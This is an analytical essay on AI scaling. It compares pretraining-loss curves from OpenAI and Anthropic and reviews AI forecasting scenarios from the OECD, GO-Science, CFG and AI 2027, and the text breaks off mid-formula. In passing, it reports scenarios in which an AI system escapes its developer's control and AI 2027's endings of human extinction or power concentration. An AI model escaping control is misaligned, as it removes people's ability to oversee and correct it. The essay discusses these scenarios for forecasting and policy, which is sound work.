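Prediction and compression are equivalent because a compression program can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so dividing a model's loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the average number of bits per token. A million tokens would take up about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76. A model can reach the smaller size only by finding regularities that a weaker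 model missed, and in program code some of those regularities depend on what the program is for.

Weights & Biases, a machine learning software company, reports that before GPT-4.5's release, the OpenAI team behind it thought of pretraining as compression and trusted loss more than benchmarks. The team connected compression to Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction favouring the shortest programs that reproduce the data.

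OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase, which is private and so unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are much lower than those in the Chinchilla examples and aren't comparable with them. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the values below, and the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the one for GPT-4.5.

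| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki's argument resembles Branwen's from 2020 and has the same weakness, though six more years of evidence support it. It gives a reason to expect better predictors to be more capable, but no way to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted where particular abilities would fall on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki could link a loss of 0.76 to mathematics only after a model had reached it.

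### Two slopes

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

The earlier slope of 0.022 averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which is more than that slope would produce in three years. After that, loss hardly changed, except in GPT-4.5. The reasoning model o3, released two years after GPT-4, had a loss of 0.902, less than 0.01 below GPT-4's.

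The later slope is based on less than a year of releases. If that rate continues, loss would go from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next range in about five months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years.

Neither slope directly measures technical progress, because the same fall in loss represents more progress when a model is close to the floor, the lowest loss it could reach. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Pachocki lists this among the problems with using loss as a safety measure (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). To show how much the floor matters, the table converts two falls in loss into the increases in effective compute they would represent. It assumes that the gap above the floor halves with every 90-fold increase in compute, a rule taken from the 2022 Chinchilla constants.

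| Assumed floor | From GPT-4o (0.904) to GPT-4.5 (0.876) | From GPT-4o (0.904) to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 6× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 17× |
| 0.6 | 1.9× | 65× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2,800× |

These figures are rough because the rule comes from web text, and code may behave differently. Still, the figures in the GPT-4.5 column weaken the claim that the model proves scaling was working normally. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's compute and the floor is 0.5, the rule predicts a loss of about 0.78, but the actual loss was 0.876.

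One possible explanation is that compute increased by much less than tenfold, since OpenAI hasn't published the figure for either model. GPT-4o may also have had better methods or a larger share of code in its training text. If it had a larger share of code, GPT-4.5 would compare better on ordinary prose. GPT-4.5 may still have improved in line with the scaling laws, as Bengio and colleagues state, but the published losses don't confirm it.

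### Why OpenAI's curve bent

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI put most of its effort elsewhere for two years or more, then applied everything it had learned about pretraining. GPT-4o and the first reasoning model, o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or nearly identical ones. If several of the 13 models share a pretraining run in this way, the flat stretch contains fewer attempts to improve than data points. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and sees a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

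A backlog of ordinary research could produce that leap. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, two years of unused improvements would multiply effective compute by nine. Doubling the training compute as well would bring the increase to 18-fold. With a floor of 0.5, that is enough to lower the loss from GPT-4o's level to 0.76, even if research did not speed up.

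On this account, the flat years are almost no evidence for or against the premise. A scaling law predicts loss from compute, so a developer that keeps its methods and compute the same should get the same loss. The flat curve would count against the law only if OpenAI had been training much larger models throughout, and apart from GPT-4.5 there is little sign that it was. The steep part of the curve calls for similar caution, because a developer can use up a backlog only once. Loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. If that model dates from autumn 2026, the average fall was about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

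Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out data. The small sample is less of a problem because OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusual sample would tend to raise or lower all the losses together. It would bend the curve only if it suited the 2026 models in particular.

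A change of tokenizer could also distort the comparison. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same text and OpenAI didn't correct for the difference, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale. That would be a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91, in years when the reported loss was nearly flat. A tokenizer change couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched again, to shorter tokens. Getting from 0.904 to 0.76 that way would take about 19 per cent more tokens for the same text.

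The choice of code as the test text is a more serious worry. Ord also pointed out that developers now focus more on code in training, so recent models might predict code much better without having improved as much at anything else. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include.

There is some evidence against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and which one was used made little difference to how well loss predicted ability. OpenAI may have changed its training text more than those developers did, so the objection could still be right, but it would need support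 from OpenAI's losses on other kinds of text.

AI's growing role in research is another possible cause. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but OpenAI's curve steepened sevenfold. Loss isn't interchangeable with METR's measures of progress, but if AI helped OpenAI about as much as it helped Anthropic, something else must have contributed too. The timing also fits poorly, because a developer finishes pretraining months before it releases a model. The research behind the first models on the steep slope must therefore date largely from 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more at Anthropic.

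AI assistance may matter more from now on. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining, comparable to the recent one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that AI would contribute to the discoveries. If so, loss could keep falling quickly even if developers stopped increasing their training compute. That would be a reason to forecast rapid progress, but not evidence for the scaling hypothesis, which is about what additional compute achieves.

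These explanations are compatible, and the bend probably has more than one cause. A backlog seems the most likely main cause, since it explains both the flat years and the sudden fall without requiring anything unusual to have happened.

### Anthropic's second curve

Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, published a loss curve that also falls over time, which provides a partial check. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a measure of general capability.

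oaoage explains that each company measured loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the values. Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the recent fall at OpenAI is a quirk of one small test set. It doesn't answer Ord's point about code, because both companies used code.

The two curves make it hard to argue that pretraining had reached its limit by 2025, but they are weaker evidence that larger training runs caused the improvement. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so much of their improvement must have come from better methods and data. If OpenAI published the plot against training FLOP that Raschka asked for, readers could test the scaling law on both the flat stretch and the steep one.

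### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, and Anthropic's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much loss misses as a result. The comparison uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

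| Model | Reasons at length before answering | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI's original ECI gives scores similar to those on Anthropic's index, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

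However, the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 supports Pachocki. Neither is a reasoning model, so their later training was more alike, and the one whose loss was 0.028 lower scored 10 points higher. Epoch AI found that the best scores of non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, so this small fall in loss came with a gain equal to more than a year and a half of progress at that rate.

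OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that combines the two effects by giving GPT-4.5 the same later training as o3. If the gains added up, the resulting model would have an ECI of about 159. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, an ECI of 154. The combined gain could be smaller than the sum, because reinforcement learning could teach a stronger model some of the things it already knows. It could also be larger, because a model that solves more problems at the start gives the training process more successes to reward.

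Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. The largest gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. That is probably right, but the scores can't isolate its contribution. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more inference compute on each answer. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, so part of the gain depends on both the training and the extra inference compute. None of this can show up in the loss. overfeed.news reports OpenAI's own statement that reasoning step by step doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

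According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time and, apart from GPT-4.5, stayed that way until early 2026. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed the acceleration and concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

The gains from the later stages of training may be less general than those from pretraining. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. One exception is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improves the kinds of work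 developers train for.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training enables the model to access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. If that is right, reinforcement learning will eventually run short of knowledge to draw on unless pretraining keeps improving. Larsen and colleagues think that point may be a long way off. They judge it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, though the loss data can't test this judgement.

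### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

The case for loss as a guide to ability is strongest when nearly everything else stays the same. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text from the same corpus, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Models with equal loss performed equally well. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve.

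That result makes it more reasonable for Pachocki to expect new abilities at 0.68–0.70. But Du and colleagues located their thresholds after the models had crossed them, and their conditions don't hold across OpenAI's 13 models, because OpenAI has changed its data, its tokenizer and probably its architecture since GPT-3.5.

Mathematically, too, a model with lower loss can give fewer correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity won't always select the more accurate one, because loss also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions by picking whichever answer they give the higher probability. One always gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, so it is correct every time, and its loss is 0.51. The other gives the right answer 95 per cent on most questions but only 5 per cent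 on the rest, and it is correct 85 per cent of the time. Its loss is slightly lower, at 0.49, even though it makes far more mistakes.

The paper proves a stronger result for compact transformer models. If such a model can predict even one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. These results show that low loss doesn't guarantee correct predictions, but only measurements on real models can establish how often low loss accompanies wrong predictions in practice.

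Ivanov supplies some for recent open-weight models. His sample contains 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He corrected their losses for differences between tokenizers and then fitted a formula of this form:

ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

The loss is that of the pretrained model, and the release date is a proxy for all improvements made after pretraining. Together they explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The estimate for c, the rate at which scores would have risen among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52 per cent of their progress would have occurred without any fall in loss, though the interval is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent.

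On these figures, a complete halt in pretraining would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov draws this conclusion about a limit on loss, and warns that it may not apply to the closed frontier models, especially if developers responded by putting all their effort into the later stages. One reason to expect a larger slowdown is that developers of smaller models can train them on text written by stronger ones, so some of the gains at a fixed loss may depend on better pretraining elsewhere. If pretraining stopped improving everywhere, that source of gains would gradually disappear.

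The leading laboratories have at times gained much more than 6.9 points a year at a nearly constant loss. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, a rate of 24 a year, and Anthropic gained 10 in the eight months between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or 15 a year. But both periods include the move to models that reason at length, which developers can make only once, and every model in Ivanov's sample already reasoned at length. A forecaster who expects pretraining to stall should therefore start from a rate closer to Ivanov's, and raise it only with a specific reason to expect another change of that size.

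## How scenario studies use the premise and what changes without it

A forecast gives the outcome its author considers most likely, usually with a date or a probability. A scenario study describes several plausible futures so that a government or company can check how its plans would fare in each.

A forecaster can state the premise as an assumption and work out its consequences. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, for example, predicts that compute will keep growing and then examines how much investment, data, hardware and energy that would take. Scenario writers also need scenarios in which AI disappoints, and in most published studies, several things go wrong at once in those scenarios.

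### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four paths in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The researchers used evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, whose expectations mostly matched the slowing and continuing paths. The researchers didn't assign probabilities to the paths, but for each one they estimated the longest tasks that AI would complete more than half the time by mid-2030, measuring length by how long a human expert takes.

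| Path | Assumption about task length | Software | Mathematics | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 3 hours | 4 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days | 17 days | 1 hour |
| Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | Over a month | 14 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling is 10 per cent faster | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

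These figures don't depend on the scaling hypothesis. Hobbs and colleagues started from the length of tasks that AI could manage in 2025, which was doubling about every seven months for software tasks, and changed only the rate of doubling. The four-hour figure would be the same whether progress stopped because larger models were no better or because nobody would pay for them.

Hobbs and colleagues include compute in the explanations for their scenarios. They first discuss separately whether larger pretraining runs still pay off, whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other kinds of work, whether compute and data can keep growing, and whether investors will pay. They then treat these uncertainties as alternative causes of a stall. Capability might stop rising with model size or reasoning training, inputs might run short, or investment might drop sharply. Public caution or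 government policy could also stop progress. They add that a technical stall could coincide with high investment, but they don't write separate branches for the different causes. Their two variants of the stall differ in which skills still improve.

In the slowing path, larger models bring smaller gains than developers hoped, which lowers investors' returns, and developers then can't keep increasing compute. The continuing path doesn't strictly need the scaling hypothesis, because Hobbs and colleagues allow new algorithms to supply the gains if scaling doesn't.

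Scenario studies compare a stall in AI progress to passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960 because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The comparison shows how hard it is to separate technical causes from economic ones. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, so more power could still produce more speed, but most passengers would not pay the fares and few airlines could make a profit.

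### The UK government's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK's Government Office for Science in June 2026, has five scenarios grouped into three technological trajectories. Depending on the trajectory, by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most such tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The report gives no likelihoods and leaves out any intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

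GO-Science separates UK government policy from the technology, but not the scaling premise from the supply of compute. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, one of which is capability. The previous edition included constraints on inputs in an uncertainty about ownership and access, but GO-Science moved them into capability for 2026 because they are more directly connected to it. A single score now covers both how much compute developers can get and how much that compute improves their models.

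The scenarios *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* both score 1 for capability, but progress slows for different reasons in each. GO-Science describes AI's abilities in 2030 in nearly identical words for both. AI writes nearly all code and supports scientific advances, but has trouble with open-ended tasks and novel insights. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because compute is short, current architectures reach their limits, and good data for specialised work is scarce. In *Open Frontier*, it slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and developers can't get enough compute.

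*Open Frontier* is therefore compatible with the premise, and scaling could resume if chip supplies recovered. In *Slow Burn*, a recovery in chip supplies probably wouldn't be enough. GO-Science's outlook to 2040 suggests that transformative AI in that scenario would need fundamentally new architectures, perhaps ones that rely less on scaling laws.

Both scenarios also include a market correction in 2028. In *Open Frontier*, businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models and the valuations of the leading developers fall. In *Slow Burn*, the correction has mostly passed by 2030, but developers have turned to building infrastructure and selling existing models. GO-Science discusses the correction under distribution and access, separately from the technical slowdown, but no scenario includes the correction without another factor that slows progress.

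### The Plateau scenario and its faster rivals

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios that begin in mid-2025 and have two endings each. The scenarios vary in how far AI automates AI research and in whether one actor dominates. In *Plateau*, scaling yields less progress than expected. *Take-off* is the fastest scenario.

| Assumption | *Plateau* | *Take-off* |
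|---|---|---|
| Returns to compute | Capability hits a hard ceiling despite far more compute | Each generation of models helps to build a better one |
| Data | Good text runs out and synthetic data disappoints | New models learn from the reasoning of older ones |
| Investment | Private funding for new training sites dries up | Early AI agents earn enough to justify more |
| Training compute | Well over 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, then little growth | Grows more than fivefold a year and passes 10^29 FLOP by 2028 |

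The two scenarios differ in all four assumptions, so comparing them can't show how much depends on the premise. CFG treats investment as a separate trend in its background material and says a weak economy could interrupt it. *Plateau* combines a technical ceiling with an interruption in investment caused by a trade war and a looming recession.

The two endings of *Plateau* come closer to testing the premise. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI stocks fall and an "AI winter" begins. In the second, the model reliably completes much longer tasks, and investors return. An open-weight rival catches up within four months, and criminals then use altered copies of the rival's model for a wave of automated hacking. Everything up to the run is the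 same in both endings, so in the second, progress had seemed to stall partly because nobody had paid for a larger run.

Even this doesn't test the premise in isolation, because FrontierAI also tries a new training method that combines next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. If the run succeeds, the reason could be the method rather than scale. Rival firms evidently think so, since they hire away FrontierAI's researchers to learn its algorithmic secrets.

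*Take-off* assumes that pretraining alone brings diminishing returns. In the scenario, companies still train base models with ten times more compute, because a stronger base model produces more good reasoning for reinforcement learning to reward. By mid-2026, AI researchers have doubled the pace of algorithmic development, but total progress is only 1.5 times as fast because companies lack the compute to run enough experiments.

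CFG's *Diplomacy* scenario separates policy from technology more clearly. After an AI system escapes its developer's control, the United States and China stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but the companies keep improving them internally. Someone who saw only public products would notice a plateau.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story about how superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and neither ending involves a failure of scaling. Kokotajlo used the same single-path form in 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*, which CFG contrasts with multi-branch sets such as Shell's energy scenarios.

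Two quantitative models supported *AI 2027*. One estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. Such an AI would give a project the output of 30 copies of every programmer, each as good as the project's best programmer and working 30 times faster. The other model estimated the time from there to superintelligence, assuming that compute would not increase. The fastest part of the scenario therefore depends on AI finding better methods, not on further scaling.

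*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaces both with what is usually called the AI Futures Model. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point where AI could do all of a leading developer's coding. Effective compute determines the time horizon, and the supply of compute also limits how many experiments researchers can run. In most simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AI that can do nearly everything people can.

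With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in the old model.

| Change from the old model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | 1 year |

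About two of the five years come from slower growth in compute and staff, which the forecasters combine. The result looks small compared with the estimates by Whitfill and colleagues, in which a slowdown delays some milestones by seven years. The slowdowns aren't identical, but the results probably differ mainly because Whitfill and colleagues rule out an acceleration driven by AI's own research, while the AI Futures Model allows one.

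None of these four changes removes the premise. The assumption closest to it is the shape of the curve that relates time horizon to effective compute. The forecasters prefer a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last. On an ordinary exponential curve, every doubling takes the same proportional increase. Under Kokotajlo's settings, switching to the exponential curve moves automated coding from 2029 to 2034, as long a delay as all the changes in the table combined. Users of the model can also choose a curve on which each doubling takes a larger proportional increase than the last, to represent weakening returns to scale.

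How fast time horizons grow matters almost as much. If they double about every four months, as they had since developers began scaling up reinforcement learning, the ordinary exponential gives 2030 instead of 2034. Kokotajlo was reluctant to rely on that rate because developers couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning compute so quickly.

After AI takes over research, compute becomes important again. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, if only AI's skill at choosing research directions improves, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before in the median case. Successive doublings get faster in only 38 per cent of simulations. In some of the others, the acceleration stops and developers need more compute to reach superintelligence. The scaling hypothesis therefore matters most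 in the slower simulations.

The forecasters don't include a separate scenario in which AI progress stalls, but they allow for one by giving some probability to very late dates. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that automated coding would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6 per cent chance that AI able to do almost everything a person can would still not exist in 2050. These numbers are easier to criticise than an OECD scenario with no probability, but they don't distinguish between the possible causes of a stall either.

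### AI 2040, where governments decide

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes what its authors think should happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The technology is the same with or without the deal, so the whole ten-year difference comes from policy. Even with the delay, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

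According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but total compute still grows about 100-fold by 2033 (about 4.6-fold a year) and another 100-fold by 2040 (about 1.9-fold a year). If the premise holds, governments also have to restrict how developers use this compute, because they could build better models with old methods by making them larger. Under the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, 10,000 times the training compute would lengthen a model's time horizon about 60-fold.

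*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the extra compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. The objection is strongest if the premise holds. If making models larger no longer improved them, the extra chips would be less dangerous, though developers could still use them to run more AI researchers and more experiments.

The deal also has to keep chips out of secret projects. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world had nearly 600 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2030, as recent growth would imply, the untraced 1.5 per cent would be about 9 million. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million. The untraced chips could therefore support a run nearly half that size, but only if someone brought them together.

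### Funding stalls and technical stalls

The table lists the causes that each study gives for its slow branches.

| Branch | Returns to scale weaken | Compute or data runs short | Investment falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, *Progress Stalls* | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| OECD, *Progress Slows* | Yes | Yes | Yes, after weak returns |
| GO-Science, *Slow Burn* | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2028 |
| GO-Science, *Open Frontier* | No sign of it | Yes, after conflict | Yes, in 2028 |
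| CFG, *Plateau* | Yes, or so it seems | Yes | Yes |

Only *Open Frontier* includes a slowdown without a technical failure, and no branch combines a technical failure with continued high investment. Of the four combinations of premise and company behaviour, the studies mostly describe the one in which both fail.

To see why the mixture matters, suppose the largest training run in 2027 uses 10^27 FLOP and costs $1 billion. For three years nobody trains a larger model or finds a better method, but price-performance keeps improving 1.35-fold a year. In 2030 a developer pays for a run ten times as large. If the premise holds in this example, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability index.

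| | Investors lost confidence | Returns to scale ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, 2027–2030 | 160 | 160 |
| Cost of the larger run in 2030 | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Score after the larger run | 170 | About 160 |
| What would restart progress | Money | A new method |

The two scenarios look the same for three years. In the first, a larger training run could still improve the technology, and the cost of that run falls from $10 billion in 2027 while everyone waits. Progress could resume within a year if a developer already had enough chips, because training takes only a few months.

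The warning signs would also differ. If a developer needs a new data centre, construction takes one to two years and is visible to outsiders, but a new method might give no warning. GO-Science makes a related point about *Slow Burn*, where slower progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

A mixed branch also hides how likely each cause of a stall is. In the earlier illustration, the premise had a 70 per cent chance of holding, and the three combinations other than continued success added up to 44 per cent. In about a third of those cases (14 out of 44), the premise held but companies had stopped scaling. A minister who heard only that a stall had a 44 per cent chance wouldn't know how likely it was that someone else could restart progress by paying for it.

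The length of a funding stall would depend on its cause. Investors who panic can return within a year or two, but companies that have reached the limit of what they can afford may have to wait for chips to get cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a stall of the second kind, in which repeating this decade's scaling takes until about 2050. The technology would still improve slowly during those years.

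A funding stall may also take time to show up in new models. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose total compute growth slows could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the total.

A department that only needs to know which jobs AI could do in 2030 can use the same branch whatever stopped progress, and fewer branches make a workshop easier to run. But decisions that extend beyond 2030, such as whether to keep safety rules in place during a quiet period, require separate branches for different causes.

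### Branches that events have overtaken

Several slow branches were out of date by December 2026, at least in part.

| Branch | What it describes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, *Progress Stalls* | Four-hour software tasks in 2030 | METR measured 12 hours in February 2026 |
| OECD, *Progress Slows* | Researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030 | By Todd's count, AI solved an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
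| GO-Science, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* | AI still limited at producing novel insights in 2030 | Overtaken in mathematics |
| CFG, *Plateau* | Progress levels off and funding dries up by late 2026 | AI reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending |

The OECD's stall figure was out of date in the month of publication. Going from about two hours to 12 requires more than two and a half doublings, which would take well over a year even on the accelerating path. The figure for the slowing path may soon be out of date too. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months after February 2026, they would reach two days between May 2026 and April 2027, depending on whether a day means eight working hours or 24.

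The comparison is limited because METR's tasks come from software, where AI is unusually strong. GO-Science cautions that the 12-hour figure doesn't imply the same autonomy in other work. The mathematics results also leave open other parts of its slow scenarios, such as AI's trouble with open-ended tasks or with remembering skills it learns on the job.

*Plateau* was wrong about both compute and capability. CFG expected the largest public models to use well over 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and still disappoint. The largest known run at that time was less than half that size, yet AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. That improvement is strong evidence against a ceiling at 2025 levels of ability. It is weaker evidence about the returns to larger runs, because so much of it came from better methods. The world was not short of new chips either; Epoch AI found in November 2026 that compute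 capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

The pace of AI research has so far been closer to *Take-off*. In that scenario, CFG has AI making total progress 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic, though uncertain, was about twice the old pace. But CFG explained the acceleration with training compute growing more than fivefold a year, and no known run showed such growth between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

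*AI 2027* has been less accurate about ordinary work. It forecast time horizons more than 100 times as long as those Naam found on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Its old model's median date for a superhuman coder, January 2027, is a month away, and developers have published no evidence of one.

It may soon become harder to tell which scenario is unfolding. METR needs people to complete its tasks for comparison with AI, and paying them to do month-long tasks is very expensive. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027. Without those measurements, it would be hard to distinguish the OECD scenario in which progress continues from the one in which it accelerates.

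### Reasons to keep a stall branch

If AI passes the level at which a scenario assumed it would stall, that is a reason to revise the level, but AI could still stall later. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly through 2027 and then plateaus.

The best argument for such a branch is that most of the relevant range is untested. A curve that holds at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, could bend well before 2 × 10^29. Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. If OpenAI's rapid pretraining progress came from a backlog of unused improvements, the company can use them only once. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, partly because reinforcement learning was becoming a large share of training compute. Progress did not slow in the first year, but the compute problem behind the prediction remains.

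None of these studies includes a scenario in which only funding fails. This omission is odd because a funding stall has become easier to imagine now that the largest technology companies may need to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at this pace. A financial shock could then stop training runs from growing even if every scaling law still held.

Someone revising the scenarios could write a separate branch for each kind of stall, starting both from AI's abilities in December 2026. In either branch, the effects on jobs and security could keep growing for years after the models stopped improving, because companies would keep finding uses for them. GO-Science warns that AI could do significant harm through cyberattacks and misuse of its scientific abilities even without dramatic improvements, and CFG argues that wider use of existing models would be enough to change the nature of work.

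## Whether continued scaling favours the largest developers

Scenario writers also have to decide who will have the most capable AI. Some of CFG's scenarios have one dominant actor, while in GO-Science's *Open Frontier*, businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models. People often infer from the scaling hypothesis that if more compute reliably yields better models, the developers with the most compute will pull ahead.

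*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) questions what it calls the "Big Compute" assumptions behind this inference. On this view, powerful models need huge, expensive computing clusters, so few companies can build them and regulators can keep track of those few.

The scaling hypothesis supports only part of the inference that continued scaling favours the largest developers. If two developers use the same methods and data, the one with more compute should get the better model. But the hypothesis does not establish how much better that model will be, or how soon the other developer can match it. The inference therefore relies on an unstated assumption that a lead in compute becomes a lasting lead in ability.

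### How the gap can close while the compute lead grows

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that continued scaling does not give the largest developers a lasting advantage in pretraining loss. It compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leading developer, who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, cheaper computation increases effective compute 1.4-fold a year and better methods increase it 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold.

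They use a scaling law that assumes the best balance of model size and data, so that loss depends only on compute:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

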